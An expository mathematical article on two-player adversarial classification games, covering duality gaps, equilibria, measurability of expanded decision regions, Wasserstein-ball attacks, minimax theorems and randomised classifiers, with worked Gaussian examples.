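# Equilibria and zero duality gap in adversarial classification games

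## The game between a classifier and an adversary who moves the inputs

An adversarial classification game is a two-player, zero-sum game between a classifier, which labels inputs 0 or 1, and an adversary, who knows the true labels and moves each input a limited distance to cause errors. The game is zero-sum because the classifier's error rate is both its loss and the adversary's gain. The main mathematical question is whether a classifier that must reveal its rule before the adversary acts does worse than one that can wait for the adversary's move. If the order of play makes no difference, the game has a value, and if each player also has an optimal strategy, the two strategies form an equilibrium.

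Statisticians studied a version of this problem before machine learning researchers did. In robust hypothesis testing, which goes back to Peter Huber, the task is to decide which of two distributions produced the data, although the data follow neither exactly. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, point out that minimising classification errors is the same task as hypothesis testing, so the robust versions of the two problems are also related. In Huber's contamination model, a small fraction of the data may come from any distribution. The adversary here can instead move every input, but only a short distance. Interest in this kind of adversary came from neural networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that tiny perturbations make such networks err, and Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial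 Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, cite a case in which a yellow sticker makes a network misread a stop sign. Researchers proposed defences, but stronger attacks often broke them, which left open how much of the error any defence could remove.

### The players and the payoff

Inputs are points x in Euclidean space. Those of class 0 follow a distribution p0 and those of class 1 a distribution p1, and the classes make up shares w0 and w1 of the data (1/2 each unless stated). A classifier amounts to a set A, its decision region: it labels 1 every input in A and labels 0 every input in the complement, A^c. With no adversary about, it errs on class-0 inputs inside A and class-1 inputs outside it, at a rate of

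w0 p0(A) + w1 p1(A^c).

The classifier minimizes this clean error by giving each point the label whose weighted density is larger there, and the minimum is called the Bayes error. For equal weights, it equals (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p0 and p1 assign to the same set. The Bayes error is therefore 1/2 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap.

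The adversary sees an input together with its true label and may move it to any point within a distance epsilon, the budget. A class-0 input leads to an error as soon as some point of A lies within reach. Write A^epsilon for the expansion of A, the set of all points within distance epsilon of some point of A. The error rate under the worst permitted movement, the adversarial risk, is then

R(A) = w0 p0(A^epsilon) + w1 p1((A^c)^epsilon).

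The adversary can make the classifier misclassify any input within epsilon of the boundary of A, whichever class the input belongs to. A good choice of A therefore has to keep its boundary away from where data are dense, even if a boundary there would separate the classes well.

In this definition, an input keeps its original label when the adversary moves it, so a class-0 input pushed far into the class-1 region still counts as class 0. Even a perfect classifier can therefore have positive adversarial risk, whereas it would never err under another definition some authors use, which compares the classifier's answer with the correct label at the new location. Pydi and Jog (2022) note in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that zero risk is possible only if the two classes occupy regions at least 2 epsilon apart.

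To treat the adversary as a player, we need a set of strategies that does not depend on the classifier. We get one by having the adversary choose a perturbed distribution p0' for class 0 and p1' for class 1. The adversary can choose any p0' obtainable from p0 by moving no mass farther than epsilon. These distributions form the infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius epsilon around p0, and p1' must lie in the corresponding ball around p1. Most Wasserstein distances between distributions average over the movement of mass, but the infinity version depends only on the farthest that any mass moves. If one per cent of the mass moves ten units and the rest stays put, the average movement is 0.1 but the infinity-Wasserstein distance can be 10. The infinity version is therefore the one needed when the adversary has a strict limit on every input. The ball also contains randomised attacks, since the mass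 at one point may split and go to several destinations.

The payoff, which the classifier wants small and the adversary wants large, is the error rate of A on the perturbed data:

r(A, p0', p1') = w0 p0'(A) + w1 p1'(A^c).

For a fixed region A, the adversary's largest payoff is the adversarial risk R(A), provided the relevant sets have well-defined probabilities. The adversary achieves it by moving each class-0 input in A^epsilon to a point of A within range, and each class-1 input in (A^c)^epsilon to a point outside A within range.

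### Who moves first

Suppose the classifier moves first. It commits to A, the adversary answers with the worst attack on A, and a classifier that foresees this picks the region with the smallest adversarial risk. Its best guarantee is

U = inf over A of [ sup over (p0', p1') of r(A, p0', p1') ],

where inf and sup stand for minimum and maximum, with allowance for the case in which choices come arbitrarily close to the extreme without reaching it.

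Now reverse the order. The adversary commits to a pair (p0', p1'), and the classifier, knowing the pair, answers with the best region for it. That answer yields the Bayes error of the perturbed pair, so the adversary looks for the two distributions in the balls that are hardest to tell apart:

L = sup over (p0', p1') of [ inf over A of r(A, p0', p1') ].

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) stress in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that this order of play requires the adversary to choose a perturbation for every input before seeing the classifier.

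Moving second can never hurt. For any region A and any permitted pair (p0', p1'),

inf over B of r(B, p0', p1') ≤ r(A, p0', p1') ≤ sup over (q0, q1) of r(A, q0, q1).

The left end does not depend on A and the right end does not depend on (p0', p1'), so taking the supremum on the left and the infimum on the right gives L ≤ U, which is called weak duality. The difference U − L is the duality gap. If the gap is zero, the common value of L and U is the value of the game.

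Many simple games have a positive gap. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first pays the second one unit if the choices match and nothing otherwise. If the payer moves first, the other player matches the choice and the payer loses 1. If the payer moves second, the payer picks the opposite face and loses 0. So U = 1, L = 0 and the gap is 1, the largest possible with these payoffs. No pair of choices is stable, because one player would always gain by switching. The usual remedy is to let the players randomise. If the payer tosses a fair coin, the payer's expected loss is 1/2 whatever the opponent does, and it is also 1/2 whatever the payer does if the opponent tosses a fair coin.

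The same problem may arise in classification. Two attacks can be averaged into a third by applying each to half of the mass, but two decision regions cannot be averaged into a third, because a point that lies in only one of them would have to receive each label with weight one half. A randomised classifier allows this by giving each input a probability of each label, and the adversary knows the probabilities but not the draw. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, state this enlarged game for any number of classes and recall that an optimal classifier and an optimal attack then exist under mild conditions. It is harder to determine whether plain decision regions do as well.

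### What an equilibrium requires

A full solution of the game in plain decision regions needs a yes to each of these questions:

1. Is the duality gap zero?
2. Is there an optimal region, one whose adversarial risk equals U?
3. Is there an optimal attack, a pair (p0', p1') whose Bayes error equals L?

Whether the duality gap is zero and whether the players have optimal strategies are separate questions. Suppose one player names a positive number and pays that amount, while the other does nothing. The gap is zero and the value is 0, but the payer has no optimal strategy, because there is always a smaller positive number. In matching pennies without randomization, both faces are optimal for both players, because each secures the best available guarantee, but the gap is 1.

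A pure equilibrium is one region and one pair of perturbed distributions, each a best reply to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. Suppose all three answers are yes. Let V be the value, A an optimal region and (p0', p1') an optimal attack. Then

V = sup over (q0, q1) of r(A, q0, q1) ≥ r(A, p0', p1') ≥ inf over B of r(B, p0', p1') = V.

Both ends of the chain of inequalities equal V, so everything between them equals V too. The first resulting equality means that no other attack does more damage to A, and the second means that no region does better than A against (p0', p1'). The pair is therefore an equilibrium. The argument used only the optimality of A and the attack, so any optimal region forms an equilibrium with any optimal attack.

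The converse also holds. If a region and an attack are best replies to each other, the region keeps the risk at or below their joint payoff against every attack, and the attack keeps it at or above that payoff against every region. Hence U ≤ L, and since weak duality gives L ≤ U, the two are equal. A pure equilibrium therefore exists exactly when all three answers are yes. Pydi and Jog proved in 2021 that they are in Euclidean space.

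If the gap is zero but one of the players lacks an optimal strategy, the game still has a delta-approximate equilibrium for every positive delta. This is a region and an attack such that neither player can improve the payoff by more than delta by changing alone. To find one, we can choose a region whose adversarial risk is within delta/2 of the value and an attack whose Bayes error is within delta/2 of it. Their joint payoff then also lies within delta/2 of the value, so neither player can gain more than delta by switching. For practical purposes, approximate equilibria are nearly as good as an exact one, although they give no single boundary or attack to study.

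### Two bell curves on a line

The following example shows how a region and an attack can each be used to prove the other optimal. Let p0 and p1 be normal distributions with means −1 and 1, standard deviation 1 and equal weights, and let the budget be 0.5. Write Q(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

Suppose the classifier assigns label 1 to every x above 0. With no adversary, it misclassifies class-0 inputs that lie more than one standard deviation above their mean. By symmetry it errs equally often on class 1, so the clean error is Q(1) = 0.159. The adversary can move any class-0 input above −0.5 across the boundary. These inputs lie more than half a standard deviation above their mean, so the adversarial risk is Q(0.5) = 0.309, and U is at most 0.309.

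If the adversary goes first, adding 0.5 to every class-0 input and subtracting 0.5 from every class-1 input, the perturbed distributions are N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.5, 1). Their densities cross at 0, so the classifier's best reply is again to label everything above 0 as class 1. Its error is then Q(0.5) = 0.309, so L is at least 0.309. Since L cannot exceed U, both equal 0.309. The game therefore has a value, and both the region and the attack are optimal.

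Many of those shifts cause no errors themselves, but they keep the classifier from exploiting the attack when the adversary commits first. For example, a class-0 input at −3 moves to −2.5, where the classifier still labels it correctly. Against a classifier already committed to the boundary at 0, the adversary could cause the same error rate by shifting only the class-0 inputs between −0.5 and 0 and the class-1 inputs between 0 and 0.5. But if the adversary commits to this smaller attack first, the interval from 0 to 0.5 contains only class 0, and the interval from −0.5 to 0 contains only class 1. A classifier that knows this can swap the labels on those two intervals and err only on class-0 inputs above 0.5 and class-1 inputs below −0.5. Its error rate is then Q(1.5) = 0.067, less than half its rate with no adversary. A best reply to an optimal region therefore need not be an optimal attack.

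The same calculation works for any budget up to 1 and gives a value of Q(1 − epsilon):

| Budget epsilon | Value of the game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 |
| 0.25 | 0.227 |
| 0.5 | 0.309 |
| 0.75 | 0.401 |
| 1 or more | 0.5 |

Once epsilon reaches 1, the adversary can shift both means to 0. The perturbed classes are then identical, so no classifier can have a risk below 1/2. The classifier can guarantee 1/2 by giving every input the same label, which misclassifies one whole class whatever the adversary does. An equilibrium still exists, but the optimal region has changed from a half-line to the whole line or the empty set. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that the midpoint threshold is optimal exactly when epsilon is at most half the distance between the means, and the constant classifiers exactly when it is at least that. Beyond this point the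 threshold's adversarial risk exceeds 1/2, reaching 0.691 at epsilon = 1.5. Pydi and Jog (2019) show more generally that, for equal weights, the optimal risk is 1/2 when the infinity-Wasserstein distance between p0 and p1 is at most 2 epsilon, since the adversary can then make the classes identical by moving each one half of the way.

In higher dimensions the adversary can choose the direction of the attack. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, solve the case of two normal distributions with equal weights, the same covariance and opposite means. They show that shifting the means is again an optimal attack and that a linear boundary is an optimal reply. In an example with two uncorrelated features of unit variance, the class-1 mean is (1, 0.3), the class-0 mean is (−1, −0.3), and the adversary can move each feature by up to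 0.5. The adversary removes the difference between the means in the second feature and halves it in the first, which leaves means of (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) and a Bayes error of 0.309. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first feature also has an adversarial risk of 0.309, so the attack and the classifier are both optimal.

Without an adversary, the best classifier would use both features and reach an error of 0.148, compared with 0.159 for the strong feature alone. Under attack, the classifier that uses both has a risk of 0.337. Because the weak feature reduces error on clean data but increases risk under attack, the classifier has to trade accuracy for robustness here, unlike on the line.

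### Unavoidable error as a property of the data

Weak duality alone gives a lower bound on the error of every classifier. Shifting the two bell curves, a single attack fixed in advance, proves that no classifier can have an error below 0.309. But such bounds might be too optimistic. If the duality gap were positive, even the best attack would give a bound below the error that classifiers can achieve when they move first. The difference would be the extra error caused by revealing the classifier's rule to the adversary, and secrecy or randomisation might reduce it.

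When the duality gap is zero, the smallest adversarial risk equals the largest Bayes error over pairs of distributions in the two balls. This value depends on p0, p1, the weights and the budget, not on the model. In the one-dimensional example, the adversary raises the best achievable error from 0.159 to 0.309, and no choice of classifier can remove that increase of 0.150.

Frank and Niles-Weed use a result of this type, proved for training losses, to suggest an explanation of transfer attacks, in which a perturbation designed to fool one neural network also fools another. An optimal attack is a best reply to every optimal classifier, so an adversary who has found such an attack does not need to know which optimal classifier is in use. The argument strictly covers only optimal classifiers, and it extends to trained networks only as far as their risk is close to the optimum. Bhagoji and colleagues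 found in 2019 that robustly trained image classifiers fell short of the optimum, and that the gap widened as the adversary's budget grew.

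## When the adversarial risk is well defined, and which descriptions of the adversary agree

The adversarial risk R(A) is defined only if the expansions of A and of its complement both have probabilities. A distribution on Euclidean space gives a probability to every Borel set, meaning any set built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. The expansion of A is a union of usually uncountably many closed balls, one for each point of A. Such a union need not be Borel, even if A is.

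Ordinary classifiers avoid this difficulty. The expansion of an open set is open and that of a closed set is closed, so a network that assigns label 1 wherever a continuous score is positive has a well-defined risk. On the real line, every region has a well-defined risk, because a union of intervals of positive length is a countable union of disjoint intervals. But U is an infimum over all regions, and proofs that an optimal region exists take limits of sequences of regions. These limits may be neither open nor closed, so the theory needs a definition of the risk that applies to every region.

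### A Borel region whose expansion is not Borel

The standard counterexample appears in *On the existence and uniqueness of p-harmonious functions* (Luiro, Parviainen and Saksman, 2012), a study of a random game called tug-of-war. The paper credits the example to Tapani Hyttinen, and Pydi and Jog adapt it to classifiers. It uses the classical fact that a Borel set in the plane can have a projection onto the horizontal axis that is not Borel. Let S be such a set inside the square [−epsilon, epsilon]², and let S1 be its projection, the set of all x1 for which some (x1, x2) lies in S.

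Now bend the square into a half-cylinder of radius epsilon around the x1-axis by lifting each point (x1, x2) to

(x1, x2, √(epsilon² − x2²)).

Let A be the lifted copy of S. It is a Borel set in three-dimensional space, because the lifting is continuous and dropping the third coordinate undoes it. The squared distance from a point (t, 0, 0) on the axis to a lifted point is

(t − x1)² + x2² + (epsilon² − x2²) = (t − x1)² + epsilon².

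This is at most epsilon² only when t = x1, so (t, 0, 0) belongs to A^epsilon exactly when t belongs to S1. If A^epsilon were Borel, its intersection with the axis would be Borel too, and so would S1, which contradicts the choice of S.

The set A matters even though it has zero volume, because an adversary can move an input to a single point, so changing the classifier on a set of zero volume can greatly change its adversarial risk. Suppose both classes have densities and equal weights, and the classifier labels everything 0, for a risk of 1/2. If it switches to label 1 at the points with rational coordinates, its clean error stays at 1/2, but every input now has points of both labels within reach, so the adversarial risk rises to 1. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, also study a weaker adversary who cannot exploit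 sets that are negligible under a chosen reference measure, but they use that version mainly as a step towards solving the original problem.

Every point of the axis is at least epsilon from A, so the half-cylinder works only if the adversary can move an input by the full epsilon. Bungert and colleagues therefore let the adversary move each input by strictly less than epsilon. The expansion is then a union of open balls, so it is always open. This removes the difficulty but slightly changes the game.

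### Extending the probabilities to more sets

We can instead keep closed balls by assigning probabilities to more sets. If a set lies between two Borel sets of equal probability, it must have that probability too. A set is universally measurable if, under every distribution, it lies between two such Borel sets, which may depend on the distribution.

The expansion A^epsilon of a Borel set A is always universally measurable. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) give a short proof in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*. The pairs (x, a) with a in A and x within epsilon of a form a Borel set, and A^epsilon is the projection of this set onto the first coordinate. Projections of Borel sets are analytic sets (continuous images of Borel sets), and by a classical theorem, every analytic set is universally measurable. S1 in the half-cylinder example therefore has a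 definite length, although it is not Borel. The proof works in any complete separable metric space.

It does require A itself to be Borel. Awasthi and colleagues also state that in Euclidean space the expansion of any universally measurable set is universally measurable, and Frank and Niles-Weed repeat the claim, but the proof has a gap. It treats the set of pairs (h, x + h), with x in A and h of length at most epsilon, as if it contained every combination of such an h with a point of A^epsilon. If A contains only the origin, the set contains only pairs of the form (h, h) and misses every combination of two different points. The gap matters in arguments that expand a set, take the complement and expand again, since the set in the middle need not be Borel. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification*, avoid this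 problem by admitting only Borel classifiers and using the extended probabilities just to compute their risks. They prove that an optimal classifier exists among these.

Pydi and Jog offer another repair for Euclidean space, which admits all Lebesgue measurable regions, those that differ from a Borel set by part of a Borel set of zero volume. Compare A^epsilon with the open expansion, the points whose distance to A is less than epsilon, and the closed expansion, the points whose distance is at most epsilon. Distance here means the infimum over points of A, which no point of A need attain. For A = (0, 1] on the line, the three sets are

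- open expansion: (−epsilon, 1 + epsilon)
- A^epsilon: (−epsilon, 1 + epsilon]
- closed expansion: [−epsilon, 1 + epsilon].

In general A^epsilon lies between the other two sets, which are Borel and differ by the set E of points at distance exactly epsilon from A. So it is enough to show that E has zero volume.

Take a point e of E and a radius r of at most epsilon. Some point a of A lies within epsilon + r/4 of e. Walk from e towards a for a distance r/2, and draw a ball of radius r/4 around the place you reach. Every point of this ball is closer to a than

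(epsilon + r/4) − r/2 + r/4 = epsilon,

so it belongs to the open expansion and not to E. The small ball also lies inside the ball of radius r around e. However far we zoom in on a point of E, then, a hole a quarter as wide as the view is missing from E. A set with such holes at every small scale is porous. In d dimensions the hole takes up a fraction 4^(−d) of the volume, whereas a set of positive volume fills almost all of a small enough ball around almost every one of its points. E therefore has zero volume, and A^epsilon is Lebesgue measurable.

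This makes the adversarial risk well defined if p0 and p1 have densities, because sets of zero volume then have probability zero. Pydi and Jog state the result for all distributions, but it fails without densities. In the plane, let p0 be uniform on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), let V be a subset of [0, 1] that has no well-defined length, and let A consist of the points (v, epsilon) with v in V. A has zero area, so it is Lebesgue measurable. Its expansion A^epsilon meets the segment exactly in the points (v, 0) with v in V, so p0(A^epsilon) is undefined. A is also not universally measurable, which contradicts a remark by García Trillos and colleagues that Lebesgue and universal measurability coincide in Euclidean space. For distributions without densities, the safe choice is to admit only Borel regions.

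### Five ways to describe the adversary

Researchers have modelled the adversary in several ways that sound interchangeable:

- **Worst point.** The adversary moves each input to the worst point within epsilon, which gives the risk in terms of A^epsilon.
- **Transport maps.** The adversary picks a measurable function for each class that sends every x to some f(x) within epsilon. Equal inputs of the same class go to the same place.
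- **Markov kernels.** For each x and each class, the adversary picks a probability distribution over the points within epsilon and draws the new location from it.
- **Infinity-Wasserstein balls.** The adversary picks perturbed distributions p0' and p1', as in the payoff r(A, p0', p1').
- **Closed expansion.** An input counts as an error if its distance to the wrongly labelled region is at most epsilon.

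A map is a kernel that puts all its probability on one point, and every kernel produces a distribution in the infinity-Wasserstein ball. The risk under maps is therefore at most the risk under kernels, which is at most the risk under infinity-Wasserstein balls.

The closed expansion can give a higher risk than the others because it can include inputs that must move slightly more than epsilon to enter A. For example, if A = (0, 1], a class-0 input at −epsilon is at distance epsilon from A but must move more than epsilon to enter it. If class 0 has positive probability at that point, the risk computed with the closed expansion includes errors that no permitted attack can cause. If p0 and p1 have densities, this difference disappears, and so does the difference between open and closed balls.

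For distributions without densities, the choice between open and closed balls can change even the optimal risk. García Trillos and colleagues give an example with two equally likely classes, each concentrated at a single point, and an adversarial budget of exactly half the distance between the points. With closed balls, the adversary can move either class to the midpoint. Any label there is wrong for one of the classes, so the optimal risk is 1/2. With open balls, the sets of points the adversary can reach from each class do not overlap, so the optimal risk is 0.

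Such budgets are rare. Let C(epsilon) be the optimal risk with closed balls and O(epsilon) the optimal risk with open balls. For any smaller budget epsilon', we have

C(epsilon') ≤ O(epsilon) ≤ C(epsilon).

Since C never decreases as the budget grows and stays between 0 and 1, it has at most countably many jumps. At every other budget C is continuous, so O and C agree. García Trillos and colleagues prove this agreement for any number of classes, and add that at these budgets every classifier that is optimal with closed balls is also optimal with open ones.

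### The expansion identity

The central fact about a fixed region links the worst point to the infinity-Wasserstein ball. For a distribution p and a Borel set A,

max over p' in the ball around p of p'(A) = p(A^epsilon).

To see that the left side cannot be larger, take any p' in the ball. By definition there is a joint distribution of an original input x, distributed as p, and a moved input x', distributed as p', such that the two are within epsilon of each other with probability 1. Whenever x' lands in A, the original x must have been in A^epsilon. Hence

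p'(A) = P(x' in A) ≤ P(x in A^epsilon) = p(A^epsilon).

The opposite inequality requires an attack that moves every input in A^epsilon into A. But choosing a target arbitrarily for each of uncountably many inputs may give a function that is not measurable, and the moved inputs would then have no distribution.

If p has a density, the adversary needs only a countable list of targets. Let a1, a2, ... be points of A that come arbitrarily close to every point of A. The adversary moves each x to the first point on the list within epsilon of it, and leaves x where it is if there is none. This rule is measurable because it depends only on which of countably many balls contain x. Every input whose distance to A is less than epsilon ends up in A. The rule can miss only those points of A^epsilon at distance exactly epsilon, which have zero volume, so the resulting distribution p' satisfies p'(A) ≥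 p(A^epsilon). The argument also covers Lebesgue measurable regions, provided the maximum runs only over those p' that give A a probability. Pydi and Jog prove that case by treating expansions as capacities.

Without a density, the missed points may carry all the mass, as they would if p were spread along the axis of the half-cylinder. In that case Pydi and Jog use a measurable selection theorem, which says that for any Borel set of pairs (x, a), some universally measurable function picks a partner a for every x that has one. Applying the theorem to the pairs with a in A and x within epsilon of a gives a function φ on A^epsilon, which is extended by setting φ(x) = x everywhere else. Then φ(x) lies in A exactly when x lies in A^epsilon, so the moved distribution satisfies p'(A) = p(A^epsilon). Frank and Niles-Weed add that in Euclidean space one can replace φ by a Borel function that equals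 it with probability one.

The adversary chooses p0' and p1' separately, so we apply the identity to p0 with A and to p1 with A^c. The adversary's largest payoff against any Borel region A is therefore R(A). Since a map attains this maximum, the risks under maps, kernels and infinity-Wasserstein balls all equal R(A).

### General losses

The same reasoning extends to losses other than the count of errors. Let g(x) be the loss that a fixed classifier incurs on one class at location x, and let g*(x) be the supremum of g over all points within epsilon of x. The set where g* exceeds a number t is exactly the expansion of the set where g exceeds t. If g is Borel, g* is therefore universally measurable and has a well-defined expectation. Frank and Niles-Weed prove for every Borel g that

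E_p[g*(x)] = sup over p' in the ball around p of E_p'[g(x)].

One direction holds because g(x') ≤ g*(x) whenever x' is within epsilon of x. The other follows by constructing, for any chosen delta, a Borel map that comes within delta of the worst loss at almost every input. The expansion identity is the case where g equals 1 on A and 0 elsewhere.

For a general loss there may be no worst attack. Suppose the loss on the real line is g(x) = x for x < 1 and g(x) = 0 for x ≥ 1. With a budget of 0.5, the adversary can move an input at 0.8 to make the loss arbitrarily close to 1, but never equal to 1. The 0-1 loss always has a worst attack because it takes only two values. So does any upper semicontinuous loss, meaning one whose value at a point is never below the limit of its values along a sequence approaching that point. Pydi and Jog assume upper semicontinuity when they prove that maps and kernels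 agree with the other descriptions, but in Euclidean space the agreement follows without it from the near-optimal maps of Frank and Niles-Weed.

The following table collects the conditions in Euclidean space.

| Loss and region | Descriptions that give the same risk | Does a worst attack exist? |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss, A Borel | Worst point, maps, kernels, infinity-Wasserstein balls | Yes |
| 0-1 loss, A Lebesgue measurable, p0 and p1 with densities | The same four and the closed expansion | Yes |
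| Any Borel loss | Worst point, maps, kernels, infinity-Wasserstein balls | Not always |
| Upper semicontinuous loss | Worst point, maps, kernels, infinity-Wasserstein balls | Yes |

### Agreement for a fixed classifier only

These equalities hold for each fixed classifier. U, the best guarantee of a classifier that moves first, is the infimum of these risks, so it is the same for maps, kernels and infinity-Wasserstein balls. The equalities do not imply that L, the amount the adversary can guarantee by moving first, is also the same. The proof chooses the map φ to exploit one particular region A, but an adversary who moves first needs a single attack that works against every region.

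Kernels can still produce every p' that joint distributions of x and x' can in that case, because the conditional distribution of x' given x is a kernel that produces the same p'. Maps are more restrictive because they cannot split the mass at a single point, and for some distributions this lowers L. A game restricted to maps can therefore have a positive duality gap even when the game with infinity-Wasserstein balls has none.

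## General minimax theorems and why two classes need no randomisation

General minimax theorems guarantee a zero duality gap for many games in which both players can average their strategies. Ky Fan's 1953 theorem and Maurice Sion's 1958 theorem allow infinitely many strategies. Neither applies directly here because the adversary can average its strategies, but a classifier that must choose a decision region cannot. Fan's theorem does apply when the classifier can randomise, and with two classes we can turn any randomised classifier into a decision region that is at least as good.

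### The theorems of Fan and Sion

Let the adversary choose q from a set K and the classifier choose f from a set F, with payoff r(f, q). Both theorems conclude that

inf over f of [ max over q of r(f, q) ] = max over q of [ inf over f of r(f, q) ],

so the gap is zero and the adversary has an optimal strategy. Sion's theorem assumes the following:

- K is a compact convex subset of a topological vector space, and F is a convex subset of another. (In a compact set of the kind used here, every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set.)
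- For each f, the payoff is upper semicontinuous in q, and the q with payoff at least c form a convex set for every number c.
- For each q, the payoff is lower semicontinuous in f (the mirror-image condition), and the f with payoff at most c form a convex set for every c.

Fan's theorem needs no vector spaces and no notion of convergence for the classifier's strategies:

- K is a compact Hausdorff space, meaning that any two of its points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods. F may be any set.
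- For each f, the payoff is upper semicontinuous in q.
- For any q, q' in K and any s between 0 and 1, some q'' in K satisfies r(f, q'') ≥ s r(f, q) + (1 − s) r(f, q') for every f.
- For any f, f' in F and any s between 0 and 1, some f'' in F satisfies r(f'', q) ≤ s r(f, q) + (1 − s) r(f', q) for every q.

Compactness is essential. Suppose two players each name a whole number, possibly at random, and the higher number wins. Each player can average strategies, and the probability of winning is linear in both. Yet whoever moves second can name a number large enough to win with probability as close to 1 as they like, so the gap is 1. The theorems do not apply because the players can shift probability to ever larger numbers, so their strategy sets are not compact.

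### The set of attacks is convex and compact

In the classification game, K consists of the pairs (q0, q1) with q0 in the infinity-Wasserstein ball around p0 and q1 in the ball around p1. Weak convergence is the suitable notion here, and it means that the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* states that K is convex and weakly compact in any complete separable space whose closed balls are compact. In Euclidean space the proof is short and only needs to treat the ball around a single distribution p.

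The set of distributions reachable from p without moving any mass farther than epsilon is convex. If two joint distributions move p to q and to q' within this limit, their average with weights s and 1 − s moves p to s q + (1 − s) q' within the same limit.

To prove compactness, we first check that no mass escapes to infinity. For any delta > 0, there is a radius M such that p puts probability at least 1 − delta within distance M of the origin. Every q in the ball then puts probability at least 1 − delta within distance M + epsilon of the origin. Because this bound is uniform over the ball, Prokhorov's theorem implies that every sequence in the ball has a weakly convergent subsequence.

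We still have to show that the limit q is a permitted attack. The joint distributions of original and moved inputs satisfy a similar bound, so a further subsequence of them converges to a joint distribution of p and q. Every joint distribution in the sequence gives probability 1 to the set of pairs (x, x') at distance at most epsilon. This set is closed, so the weak limit also gives it probability 1.

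The last step fails if the adversary must move each input by strictly less than epsilon. A point mass at 0 can then move to epsilon − 1/n for every large n, but not to the limit epsilon. In infinite-dimensional spaces the first step fails, because closed balls are not compact.

### Why decision regions do not fit

For a fixed region A, the payoff w0 q0(A) + w1 q1(A^c) is linear in the attack, so the concavity conditions hold, but upper semicontinuity can fail. If A = (0, ∞) and the adversary places all of class 0 at 1/n, the classifier errs on the whole class for every n. As n → ∞, the class moves to 0, where the classifier is right. The payoff therefore drops in the limit, violating upper semicontinuity.

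Making A closed fixes this for class 0, but class 1 then requires A^c to be closed as well. In Euclidean space, only the empty set and the whole space are closed and have closed complements. *Mixed Nash Equilibria* avoids this problem with a loss that counts a score of exactly zero as an error for both classes. This loss is upper semicontinuous if the score is continuous.

The classifier's side fails too. Regions, represented by their indicator functions (1 on the region and 0 elsewhere), cannot be averaged, so they do not form the convex set that Sion's theorem requires. Fan's weaker condition asks only for a region that does at least as well as the average against every attack, but there may be none. Suppose both classes sit at 0 on the real line with equal weights and a budget of 1, and consider the regions (0, ∞) and the empty set:

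| Attack | Payoff of (0, ∞) | Payoff of the empty set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 to 1/2, class 1 to −1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Class 0 to −1/2, class 1 to 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Against these attacks, any region has a payoff of 0, 1/2 or 1. If its payoff in the second row is at most 1/4, then its payoff there must be 0, so it contains 1/2 but not −1/2. Its payoff in the first row is then 1, which exceeds 3/4.

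This game still has a value, 1/2, because the classes are identical. The theorems' hypotheses are sufficient but not necessary. Pydi and Jog call Fan's theorem "inapplicable in our setting" for arbitrary decision regions and use capacities and optimal transport instead. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, likewise note that the theorems of Nash and Sion do not apply to their game, in which the adversary is penalised for moving points.

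### Turning a randomised classifier into a region

Let f(x) be the probability with which a randomised classifier gives x the label 1. Its payoff is

r(f, q0, q1) = w0 E_q0[f] + w1 E_q1[1 − f].

Write f^(x) for the supremum of f over the points within epsilon of x, and f_(x) for the infimum. The adversary pushes class-0 inputs towards high values of f and class-1 inputs towards low ones, so the adversarial risk is

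R(f) = w0 E_p0[f^] + w1 E_p1[1 − f_].

For each t between 0 and 1, let A_t be the region where f exceeds t. One way to run the classifier f is to draw t uniformly from [0, 1] and then use A_t, since f(x) exceeds t with probability f(x). Not knowing t might seem to handicap the adversary. But the regions are nested, so moving a class-0 input to where f is highest is the best move against all of them at once. This is why the following level-set identity holds for every Borel function f:

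R(f) = ∫ R(A_t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

To prove it, start with a class-0 input x. As with general losses, x belongs to the expansion of A_t exactly when f^(x) > t. The values of t for which this happens form an interval of length f^(x). Averaging over x and exchanging the order of integration gives

E_p0[f^] = ∫ p0((A_t)^epsilon) dt.

A class-1 input x belongs to the expansion of the complement of A_t when some point within reach has f ≤ t. This is true for every t above f_(x) and false for every t below it. At t = f_(x) it depends on whether f attains its infimum, but a single value of t does not affect length, so the interval of t for which x belongs to the expansion has length 1 − f_(x). The class-1 terms therefore agree as well.

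Since R(f) is an average of the risks R(A_t), at least one of these regions has a risk no greater than R(f). The best guarantee of a randomised classifier is therefore U, the same as for plain regions. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that R(f) is at least the average, which is enough for this conclusion. The paper states equality only for functions that are continuous or take finitely many values, but the argument above shows these restrictions are unnecessary.

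In the example of two bell curves with means −1 and 1 and a budget of 0.5, let f rise linearly from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1. Its level sets are half-lines with thresholds spread evenly between −1 and 1. Their adversarial risks range from 0.309 for the threshold at 0 to 0.379 for the thresholds at −1 and 1. The adversarial risk of f is the average of these risks over all the thresholds, 0.334.

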